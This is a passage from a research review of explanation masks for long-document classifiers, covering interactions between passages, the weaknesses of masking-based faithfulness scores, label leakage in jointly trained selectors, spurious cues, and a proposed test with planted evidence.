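| Questions needing several articles (HotpotQA) | Sentences | 64–128 | Perplexity of the answer |
| Questions such as counting, about one passage (DROP) | Words | 256–512 | Perplexity of the answer |

The last column affects how to interpret the gain. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. If two sentences each add a fixed amount to the log-probability of an answer, their effects on its perplexity multiply, so the formula finds an interaction where the log-probability has none. This may partly explain why a weighted sum can work well on HotpotQA in ContextCite but fall short on the same dataset in ProxySPEX. The film reviews avoid this problem because the output is the classifier's score before it is converted to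 a probability. They are the clearest evidence in this group that classifiers do more than add up evidence.

These results are weaker evidence about distant passages. When the units are single words, an interaction may be between adjacent words, such as "not" and "good", and Butler and colleagues do not separate nearby interactions from distant ones. HotpotQA comes closest to a long document because its units are sentences and its facts are spread over several articles, but its prompts have at most 128 sentences and its scale exaggerates interactions.

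### Classifiers that score passages separately

Another way to test whether a task requires interactions between passages is to compare a classifier that can relate passages to each other with one that can't. If the second predicts as well as the first, the task probably requires few such interactions.

Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh (2026), in *MIL-BERT*, designed such a network for texts of almost any length. They start from *multiple-instance learning*, in which the training data gives a label for a collection but not for its members, and a collection is positive if at least one member is. Their network cuts a text into overlapping windows, usually of 256 tokens, and scores each window $x_i$ for each category $c$. The category's score for the whole text is that of its best window,

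$$s_c=\max_i\,(w_c\cdot x_i+b_c).$$

To save memory, the network first runs on all windows to find the best ones, then trains only on those. It can process texts of nearly a million tokens.

Cadigan and colleagues argue that many tasks have *signal locality*, meaning that one or a few passages are enough to support the prediction. The table compares their network with the best earlier results. Higher numbers are better in every row except the first.

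| Task | Average length in tokens | Measure | MIL-BERT | Earlier best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of a news source | 9,173 | Mean error | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Trigger warnings for stories | 3,370 | F1 | 0.37 | 0.352 |
| Gender of a celebrity, from tweets | 77,158 | F1 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Occupation, from tweets | 77,158 | F1 | 0.549 | 0.515 |
| Birth year, from tweets | 77,158 | F1 | 0.571 | 0.618 |
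| Degree of fame, from tweets | 77,158 | F1 | 0.43 | 0.551 |

The first four results show that separate scoring can achieve record results on very long inputs. A phrase like "my husband" is strong evidence of gender wherever it occurs. Cadigan and colleagues attribute the failures on birth year and fame to a lack of signal locality, which is plausible but does not imply that passages interact. The earlier best method for the tweets used weighted word counts with logistic regression and support vector machines, and a logistic regression on word counts adds up the evidence from each word. Birth year and fame may therefore depend on many weak clues spread across passages, without depending on interactions between them. The birth-year network is also a poor test of separate scoring, because Cadigan and colleagues gave it a different design that can combine several windows.

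Passages can still interact when a classifier scores them separately and takes the maximum. If two passages score $a$ and $b$ for a category, with $a\ge b\ge 0$, and the score is 0 with neither, their interaction is $a-a-b+0=-b$. A category's score can never require two passages together, but one passage can substitute for another. If someone deletes the highest-scoring window, the next highest sets the score. A mask for MIL-BERT would therefore face the full redundancy problem, even though the classifier processes every passage in isolation.

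The selected windows determine the prediction by construction, so they are natural explanations, but a model can label a collection correctly and still mislabel its members. The network that was so accurate on news sources had a mean error of 0.69 on single articles, compared with 0.27 for a method trained on labelled articles.

### Classifiers that relate passages to each other

Sun, Pian and colleagues (2023), in *LaFiCMIL*, take the opposite view, that the chunks of a document are correlated and a classifier should use this. Their network condenses each chunk of 512 tokens with BERT and then lets every chunk exchange information with every other through an attention layer. They justify the design with the inequality

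$$H(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n)\le\sum_t H(\theta_t),$$

which states that correlated chunks have less joint uncertainty than independent ones. The inequality is correct but says nothing about labels. Two chunks can be closely correlated because they discuss the same subject, while a classifier simply adds up their evidence. Two unrelated facts can interact strongly if a question requires both.

Their ablation is more informative. The table covers documents of more than 512 tokens. The first two rows show accuracy and the rest show label F1, all in per cent. "Averaged chunks" means the network takes a weighted average of the chunks without passing information between them.

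| Documents | First 512 tokens only | Averaged chunks | Related chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely one-sided news | 88.00 | 87.50 | 95.00 |
| Newsgroup messages | 86.09 | 84.97 | 87.22 |
| EU laws | 66.76 | 66.82 | 67.28 |
| EU laws, sections in reverse order | 62.88 | 64.89 | 65.04 |
| Book summaries | 60.56 | 62.50 | 65.41 |
| Two book summaries joined | 52.23 | 60.13 | 63.03 |

Relating the chunks helps on every dataset. The largest gain is 7.5 points on one-sided news, but that is only about three documents, because the test set has 65 documents and only about half are long. On EU laws the gain is less than half a point in either order. The gains of 2.9 points on each of the two sets of book summaries are better evidence that the attention layer is useful.

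It is less clear whether the layer finds dependencies between distant passages. Joining two summaries doubles the length of the text, but the halves describe different books, so nothing in one should change the meaning of the other. If the layer worked by connecting distant passages, it should help joined summaries less, relative to their length, than it helps natural documents. But it helps as much with two summaries as with one. The layer may be relating chunks within each summary, or it may just pool chunks better than a weighted average does.

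For three of the six datasets, reading the whole document and averaging the chunks is practically no better than reading the first 512 tokens. On newsgroup messages, it even lowers the score by a point. A benchmark of long documents therefore may not test whether a model uses distant text, let alone whether it combines distant passages. The human-rights cases described earlier are an exception, since reading only the first 512 tokens failed there.

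Cadigan and colleagues used four of the same datasets. On the full test sets, which include short documents, Sun and colleagues' network scores 3 to 5 points higher than Cadigan and colleagues' method on one-sided news, EU laws and book summaries, and 0.2 points lower on newsgroup messages. Relating chunks does not explain the whole lead. For EU laws, which have 4,271 possible categories, memory limits forced Cadigan and colleagues to use windows of only 64 tokens. Their score of 69.2 is below the 73.1 that plain BERT gets from the start of each document.

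The hospital records allow a similar comparison on a more specialised task. Stremmel and colleagues used discharge summaries with a median length of 1,430 tokens and measured *average precision*, which is high when a classifier ranks the correct diagnoses first.

| Classifier | Text it uses | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical BERT | First 512 tokens | 0.553 |
| Clinical BERT | All windows, highest score for each diagnosis | 0.677 |
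| Convolutional network (CAML) | Phrases of 3 to 10 words, weighted for each diagnosis | 0.695 |
| Big Bird, trained on medical text | Up to 4,096 tokens at once | 0.700 |

Reading all the windows separately scores more than 12 points higher than reading the first window alone. Reading them together adds another 2, though some of that may come from Big Bird's different training text. The convolutional network is half a point behind. On longer medical charts, with a median of about 4,000 tokens, Big Bird leads it by 5 points, 0.909 to 0.855. That lead could reflect connections between distant passages, but the whole Big Bird network had also been pretrained on 5.5 million unlabelled charts, while the convolutional network received only word embeddings trained on such text. Charts often indicate a diagnosis by its name, an abbreviation or a typical drug, so it is not surprising that a model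 can do well using short phrases.

### Length without dependence

Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Long Documents Matter?*, studied dependence on distant text in training data. They needed documents of at least 128,000 tokens from which a language model could learn to use a long context. Some documents this long refer back to earlier parts throughout, while others consist largely of passages that make sense on their own.

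One study selected long documents whose distant passages depend on each other by having a model predict each token twice, once with a long preceding text and once with a short one. A token counts as *key* if the long context raises its log-probability by more than a set amount and the resulting prediction is good enough. The study kept documents in which key tokens make up more than 5 per cent of the scored text. A model with 3 billion weights, further trained on these documents, scored higher than one trained on randomly chosen long documents, by 4.5 points on one set of long-context tests and 3.3 points on another. Both differences are averages over three training runs and are much larger than the variation between runs.

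With inputs of 128,000 tokens, scores for recalling an item from the text rose from 62.8 to 83.5. Scores for answering questions about long documents changed by at most 1.1 points at any length in the first set of tests, though they did improve in the second set. Tests that require collecting information from many places, or following a chain of variable assignments, showed no consistent gain. These detailed comparisons rest on one training run each. They fit the idea that most of the dependence Jia and colleagues detect involves looking something up, as when a name on page 90 repeats one from page 3. This kind of dependence does not require several distant passages to affect a label jointly, and a mask can handle it by keeping the earlier passage.

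### Which tasks depend on combinations

Positive interactions are most plausible in questions that need facts from several articles, because no single fact settles the answer. Even for these questions, an additive fit predicts the effects of deletions reasonably well, and the measured benefit of interaction terms depends partly on the choice of scale. Film reviews also contain interactions, measured on a scale that does not create them artificially, but these may be mostly between neighbouring words. The earlier results on QNLI and similar datasets suggest that tasks comparing two short sentences belong with the multi-article questions.

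Predicting diagnoses, trigger warnings, gender and occupation depends mainly on evidence recognisable within a short passage. This evidence often recurs, so the remaining interactions between passages are negative, and a mask is more likely to select repeated evidence than to miss a combination. Relating the chunks of EU laws to each other improves their classification by almost nothing. Predicting birth year or fame needs evidence from many places, but adding it up appears to be enough. The length of a text is a poor guide to the strength of its interactions. The tweet collections are by far the longest inputs, yet separate scoring or weighted word counts give the best results on them, while HotpotQA questions require combining passages even though the prompts can be read in a few minutes.

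None of these experiments measures interactions in research papers. A paper's repeated statements of its findings suggest negative interactions, and the link between a hypothesis, a sample and a result suggests positive ones, but a classifier that relies on style or on p-values might have neither. If so, we should expect contextual masking to make only a small difference, as it did in Luo and colleagues' ablation. ProxySPEX used between 2 and 8 times $n\log_2 n$ runs for a text of $n$ units, which would be roughly 7,000 to 28,000 runs for a paper of 400 sentences. Running a classifier the size of BERT that many times is feasible, and would directly measure how much the paper's sentences depend on each other.

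## What the usual scores can and cannot show

A higher AOPC or post-hoc accuracy would not prove that a mask had captured dependencies between the sentences of a research paper, even if those dependencies exist. Both scores come from running a classifier on a text with parts removed, and they can rise because of how the classifier reacts to gaps, how confident it is, or what the choice of sentences reveals about the label.

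### Text with gaps is unfamiliar text

A classifier trained only on complete texts may behave unpredictably when words are missing. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, measured this with BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on four datasets. They replaced the words of each text with an "unknown" symbol, starting with the most important, until the predicted category changed. Their score, *fidelity*, is 1 minus the average share of words replaced. A text whose prediction never changes adds nothing to the score.

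| All in % | Label F1, BERT | Label F1, RoBERTa | Fidelity, BERT | Fidelity, RoBERTa | Prediction never changed, BERT | Prediction never changed, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences (SST-2) | 91.0 | 92.0 | 49.1 | 45.5 | 35.0 | 35.5 |
| Wikipedia comments | 90.3 | 90.7 | 30.4 | 11.8 | 9.0 | 86.0 |
| News-site comments | 83.6 | 83.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 | 88.0 | 94.0 |
| Climate tweets | 65.0 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 5.5 | 14.0 |

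The two classifiers are equally good at recognising abusive Wikipedia comments, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's. About 91 per cent of the comments are harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment does not make it abusive. RoBERTa is right to keep its answer on these comments, but doing so lowers its fidelity score. The averages also imply that when BERT did change its answer, about two thirds of the words had already been removed, so the change looks more like a result of damage to the text than of lost evidence.

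Masking more words can also raise the probability of a verdict. In the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words", masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowers the probability of a positive verdict from 0.99 to 0.72. Masking "the" and "and" as well raises it to 0.95, although nothing favourable is left.

Crothers and colleagues also compared the classifiers' internal representations of masked and complete texts. Masking two words moved film sentences, which average 12 tokens, well outside the training data, but made little difference to Wikipedia comments, which average 97. Deleting 20 sentences from a 400-sentence research paper leaves 95 per cent of the text, so the input for AOPC still resembles an ordinary paper. For post-hoc accuracy, by contrast, the classifier sees only those 20 sentences. Low post-hoc accuracy on long documents may partly reflect this unusual input, although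 VCCSM's training on masked papers should reduce the effect.

Comprehensiveness measures how far the probability of the predicted category falls when the rationale is removed. In *Goodhart’s Law Applies to NLP’s Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) deliberately raised this score for a film-review classifier without changing its predictions or rationales for complete reviews. They added a second network to recognise whether an input is a complete review, a rationale alone or a review without its rationale. Complete reviews go to the classifier as usual, but when the rationale is missing, the system sets the probability of the predicted category to 0. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89, and from 0.01 to 0.65 for rationales made of random words.

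One remedy is to train the classifier on masked texts as well as complete ones. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, do this only in the last stage of training, when the network learns the task. They leave half of each batch complete and mask the other half, with a random masking rate between 0 and 100 per cent for each text. On 16 datasets, this did not lower RoBERTa's performance on complete texts, though training took roughly twice as many passes through the data. When every word is masked, only the length of the text remains, so a classifier should do about as well as one that always names the most common category. Ordinary training produced classifiers that did worse than that, and the new training corrected this.

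Madsen and colleagues also test whether masked texts still look unfamiliar to the network. They compare the network's internal values for a masked test text with those for randomly masked validation texts, and calculate how likely a difference at least this large would be if both came from the same source. Only networks trained with the new method passed this test consistently. Passing doesn't prove that the masked texts look familiar, because a statistical test can fail to detect a difference.

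One test of an explanation masks the most important tenth of the words, recalculates the importance of the rest, masks the next tenth, and so on, then compares the loss of accuracy with that from random masking. Recalculating helps when evidence is repeated, because the second copy of a finding becomes important once the first is masked. On the two main datasets, the area between the two accuracy curves was 51.6 and 40.2 points for a method that deletes one word at a time, and 12.2 and 28.5 for a gradient-based method. The deletion method is expected to do well because the test also removes words.

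The remedy requires retraining, so it cannot fix the scores of a classifier already in use. For sentence masks, the training would also have to hide whole sentences, because training on texts with scattered missing words does not prepare a network for missing sentences.

### AOPC depends on the classifier as well as the mask

The single-step AOPC can rise even when the explanation stays the same. Doubling all the embeddings in the toy classifier from the worked review changes no review's label, and "superb" and "acting" remain the two most important words. But the probability for the review becomes 0.98, and deleting those two words lowers it to 0.05, so the AOPC rises from 0.70 to 0.93.

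*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows that comparing classifiers by AOPC can lead to false conclusions about their faithfulness. According to the 2025 version, normalising the scores can change the results radically and calls the conclusions of earlier studies into question. One way to normalise is to rescale each score so that 0 is the lowest value any ranking could reach on the same classifier and text, and 1 is the highest. In the toy example, both versions of the classifier would then score 1, because no other two words cause a larger fall. For a research paper of 400 sentences, a search can only approximate the highest value, because there are about 3 × 10³³ ways to choose 20 of them.

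Crothers and colleagues accept masking scores for comparing explanations of one classifier, but advise against using them to compare classifiers. Luo and colleagues' ablation compares explanations and classifiers together, since each version of VCCSM has its own classifier. Training with masks could raise AOPC if the classifier learns to rely on a few sentences, because removing them then changes its output more. It could also lower AOPC by making the classifier less sensitive to missing text. The contextual version's lead of about three points may therefore come from the classifier rather than from better explanations.

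A crossed comparison would show whether the mask or the classifier accounts for the difference. Each mask selects sentences from every paper, and each classifier then processes the paper without them, which gives four scores. If removing the contextual mask's sentences causes larger falls in both classifiers, the mask accounts for the difference. If one classifier shows larger falls whichever mask selected the sentences, the classifier does. Deleting random sentences would show how sensitive each classifier is to deletion itself.

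A fixed number of deletions also makes scores hard to compare across documents of different lengths. Twenty sentences are about 20 per cent of an average human-rights case but only 5 per cent of a research paper. If a single sentence decides the prediction, a random ranking scores about four times as high on the case as on the paper.

Deleting a fixed percentage also has a drawback. If the evidence fills eight sentences, deleting 5 per cent of the paper is more than enough to remove it all, but deleting 5 per cent of the case removes only five sentences. Neither rule treats long and short documents alike, so a study of length should report the whole curve and the curve for random deletions.

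### When the choice of sentences gives away the answer

Hsia and colleagues describe a mask that keeps only a full stop when a text is classified as positive and only a comma when it is classified as negative. Neither punctuation mark is evidence for the label, but a predicting network trained alongside the mask can learn the code and label every text correctly. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports the same problem with handwritten digits. The method of *Learning to Explain* kept a single pixel of each 784-pixel image, and its predicting network recognised 96.0 per cent of the digits. The selecting network had identified the digit from the full image and encoded it in the position of the pixel it kept.

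To expose such codes, Jethani and colleagues train a separate evaluator, *EVAL-X*, on images with pixels removed at random. EVAL-X never learns the code, so it can use only the pixels it receives. Their explanation method, *REAL-X*, applies the same idea. It trains the predicting network on random selections, then trains the selecting network to make selections from which the predicting network predicts well.

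| Method | Accuracy with its own predicting network (%) | Accuracy with EVAL-X (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Explain*, one pixel | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

Guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time, so the single pixel contains practically no evidence. INVASE, an earlier method with a context-conditioned mask, uses the whole image to compute each pixel's chance of being selected, then draws the pixels separately. Its drop of 43 points shows that separate draws do not prevent leakage.

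EVAL-X would need a change for long documents. In training it keeps each unit with a probability of one half, so it would keep about 200 sentences of a 400-sentence paper, give or take about 10. It would almost never be trained on a paper cut down to 20 sentences. Varying the masking rate from text to text, as Madsen and colleagues do, would solve this.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give the problem a formal definition. Let $v$ be the set of kept units, $a$ their content, and $E_v=1$ the event that the mask chose exactly this set. An explanation *encodes* if, for some selections that occur with positive probability,

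$$q(y\mid x_v=a,\,E_v=1)\neq q(y\mid x_v=a).$$

The right side is the probability of the label $y$ given only the content of the kept units. The left side is the probability given both that content and the fact that the mask chose those units. If the two are equal, the mask's choice gives no information about $y$ beyond the content of the units.

By this definition, even a context-free mask can encode a little. If it hides unfavourable words and keeps neutral ones, the number of gaps gives some information about the label. But each gap carries information only about the word it hides, so only a context-conditioned mask can encode a label inferred from several sentences together. Keeping one of 400 sentences allows 400 different signals, and a yes-or-no label needs only two. Making masking decisions jointly adds capacity mainly during training, when it allows the mask to encode the label reliably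 despite random sampling.

A method that trains both networks together may gain accuracy from context without finding any dependency. None of the three scores Luo and colleagues report for VCCSM can rule this out.

The form of encoding that matters most here involves evidence that depends on other evidence. Puli and colleagues give an example with three fair coins. The third coin determines whether the label copies the first or the second, and the label matches the copied coin 90 per cent of the time. A mask that always shows the copied coin but hides the third conceals why the copied coin matters. The table gives the average log-probability of the label for an evaluator that uses only the visible coins; higher is better.

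| Visible coins | Average log-probability |
|---|---|
| The copied coin and the third coin | −0.33 |
| The copied coin only | −0.44 |
| Always the first coin | −0.61 |
| Always the third coin | −0.69 |

Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But when the mask may show only one coin, the explanation that encodes scores highest. Their own score, *STRIPE-X*, subtracts a penalty for the extra information in the choice of what to show. With a large enough penalty, every explanation that encodes ranks below every one that does not. The penalty is estimated with trained networks, so it can be wrong.

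Puli and colleagues also tried this on text. Each review has the form "My day was … and the movie was …", with an adjective in each gap, and ends with either "that is it" or an instruction to swap the adjectives. They asked Llama 3, a language model, for the sentiment about the film and for all the words it had based its answer on. For more than 70 per cent of the reviews, the model picked the adjective that described the film but left out the final sentence, which determined whether the adjectives were swapped. A reader of such a rationale would not know that the two sentences depend on each other.

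Prediction scores do not show whether a mask has omitted a unit that determines which other units matter. In one of Jethani and colleagues' simulations, each input had eleven numbers, and the eleventh determined which of the other ten affected the label. REAL-X always kept the eleventh number and INVASE kept it in 41 per cent of cases, yet INVASE's own predictions were slightly more accurate, at 71.3 against 70.1 per cent. A mask can show a dependency only if it has room for every unit involved. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to a single unit, it left out the controlling unit for at least 80 per cent of simulated inputs.

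EVAL-X can also give high scores to rationales that don't show how the classifier reached its answer. Hsia and colleagues built rationales from the words most typical of the predicted label, using nothing about the classifier except that label. These words may well be real evidence about the film. With ten of them per film review, the evaluator was right 83.7 per cent of the time, against 92.5 per cent for the classifier on full reviews. Hsia and colleagues count only a drop of more than 10 per cent as a sign of encoding, so this drop is too small to count.

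### Settling on a spurious cue

A selecting network and a predicting network can also both rely on a cue that is visible in the text but has nothing to do with the task. In *Invariant Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) planted such a cue in IMDB film reviews by adding commas and full stops at the beginnings of sentences. The choice of mark matched the review's verdict 90 per cent of the time in one half of the training data and 70 per cent in the other. In the test reviews it matched only 10 or 30 per cent of the time, so a network that relied on it would usually be wrong.

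Chang and colleagues retrained Lei and colleagues' method on reviews with planted punctuation. Its rationales included the punctuation in 78.24 per cent of test reviews, and its accuracy was 72.25 per cent. Chang and colleagues' own method never selected the punctuation and reached 87.05 per cent. It trains two predicting networks, one of which also receives as input which half of the data a review comes from. Training penalises the selecting network when this extra input improves the prediction. Selecting the punctuation leads to a penalty because the punctuation is more reliable in one half than in the other, whereas a phrase such as "a superb film" should mean the same in both.

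The rationales with punctuation may have been faithful. If the predicting network used the commas, a mask that shows them accurately explains a bad classifier. But in joint training the selection also shapes the classifier. Once the predicting network has learned to rely on commas, showing it anything else does little to improve its predictions. Penalising evidence in the hidden part helped Brinner and Zarrieß's masks, but it would make this problem worse because the mask would then have to keep every planted punctuation mark.

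Real data contain such cues too. Chang and colleagues compared their method with Lei and colleagues' on beer reviews where the ratings for different aspects were closely correlated. With ten-word rationales for appearance, the two methods predicted the rating about equally well, at 75.20 per cent accuracy on validation reviews for Lei's and 75.65 per cent for Chang's. But only 13.5 per cent of the words Lei's method selected were about appearance, compared with 49.5 per cent for Chang's.

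This remedy requires groups of data between which a spurious cue varies in strength. The eight replication projects behind the labelled papers might provide them, but with only 300 training papers, each group would be small.

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, go further and drop the selecting network's usual training goal, which is to maximise the mutual information between the rationale and the label. They object that this goal offers diminishing returns. If "The food is very delicious" is already enough to predict the label, adding "and I like it very much" hardly improves the prediction, so training does little to encourage the network to select it. On beer reviews, they found that accuracy improved only slowly once more than about 60 per cent of a selection came from the passage people had marked.

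Their selecting network instead maximises the *norm*, or overall size, of the list of numbers the predicting network uses to represent the selection. A network tends to produce large norms for inputs that resemble what it has learned and norms near zero for unfamiliar ones. The predicting network trains as before. Average agreement with human annotations over five runs rose on all four text datasets.

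| Token F1 (%) | Mutual information | Norm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 66.5 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer, smell | 65.8 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotels, service | 46.8 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotels, cleanliness | 35.6 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

This probably does not solve the punctuation problem. A network that has learned to use commas should also represent them with a large norm, and Liu and colleagues did not plant such cues to test this. They also want the mask to keep the second statement of a verdict, which conflicts with the aim of Luo and colleagues' VCCSM to leave repetition out. If annotators mark every statement, a mask that avoids repetition could score lower on agreement with people.

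### A fair test of independent and joint masks

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by planting the evidence themselves, because they then know which units a mask should keep. Madsen and colleagues describe a 2022 protocol in which researchers planted spurious cues in real datasets and checked whether importance scores identified them. The results depended on both the model and the task, so success on planted cues does not guarantee success elsewhere. Jethani and colleagues' controlling number and Puli and colleagues' reversed adjectives are closer to the test needed here, because both involve units that depend on each other. But the reviews with reversed adjectives are only two sentences long, and testing Luo and colleagues' hypothesis requires varying the distance between dependent units.

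Such a test could start from long documents unrelated to the label. Researchers would insert ten sentences such as "Sample 3 was blue" into each one, choosing red or blue at random. A further sentence, such as "Only sample 7 counts", would identify the sample that determines the label, which is positive if that sample was blue. The mask may keep two sentences. A context-free mask cannot depend on which sample counts, so it selects the right pair about one time in ten. Context-conditioned and joint masks can both select it every time.

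This arrangement also exposes leakage. Without the sentence identifying which sample counts, the colour of one sample should allow only 55 per cent accuracy, because that sample determines the label one time in ten and otherwise matches it half the time by chance. A predicting network trained alongside the mask could reach 100 per cent from the colour alone, because the mask already selects the right sample.

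Separating joint masks from context-conditioned ones takes harder cases.

| Planted evidence | Sentences the mask may keep | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence names the sample that counts | 2 | Reading the context |
| Two named samples, each described twice; the label is whether their colours match | 3 | Avoiding repetition |
| A chain of 2, 4 or 6 sentences, each referring to the next | As many as the chain has | Finding evidence that works only together |

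In the second case, a mask that keeps both descriptions of one sample cannot also keep a description of the other sample. In the third, the earlier calculations suggest that separate draws should work less well as the chain grows and joint draws should help only up to a point.

All the masks should explain the same frozen classifier, so that their scores are comparable and the classifier cannot learn to read the label from a mask's pattern. The researchers should train this classifier beforehand on documents with whole sentences hidden at varying rates, so that masked documents resemble its training data. Before comparing the masks, they must confirm that the classifier solves the task from the full text at every distance between the dependent parts, because a mask cannot reveal a dependency that the classifier never learned.

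The selecting networks should have the same encoder and training documents. The joint network also receives its earlier decisions, and the context-conditioned network receives zeros instead, so both have the same number of weights. To separate the effect of the distance between pieces of evidence from the effect of document length, each document in one set could have 400 sentences, with the planted evidence 1, 10, 100 or 300 sentences apart. Another set could keep the evidence 10 sentences apart and vary the document length from 25 to 400 sentences.

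The main result would be how often each mask keeps a complete set of the necessary sentences. To check further for leakage, the researchers could use another network to predict the label from only the positions of the kept sentences. If they insert the evidence at random places, accuracy above 50 per cent means that the mask is leaking the label through those positions. They could also replace "Only sample 7 counts" with "Only sample 4 counts" and check that the mask still keeps that sentence and switches from the evidence about sample 7 to the evidence about sample 4.

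Planted documents take very little effort to produce, so the test need not depend on 99 papers. If two masks succeed about half the time, 1,600 documents per setting give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. Training each mask several times would show whether the difference is larger than the variation between runs.
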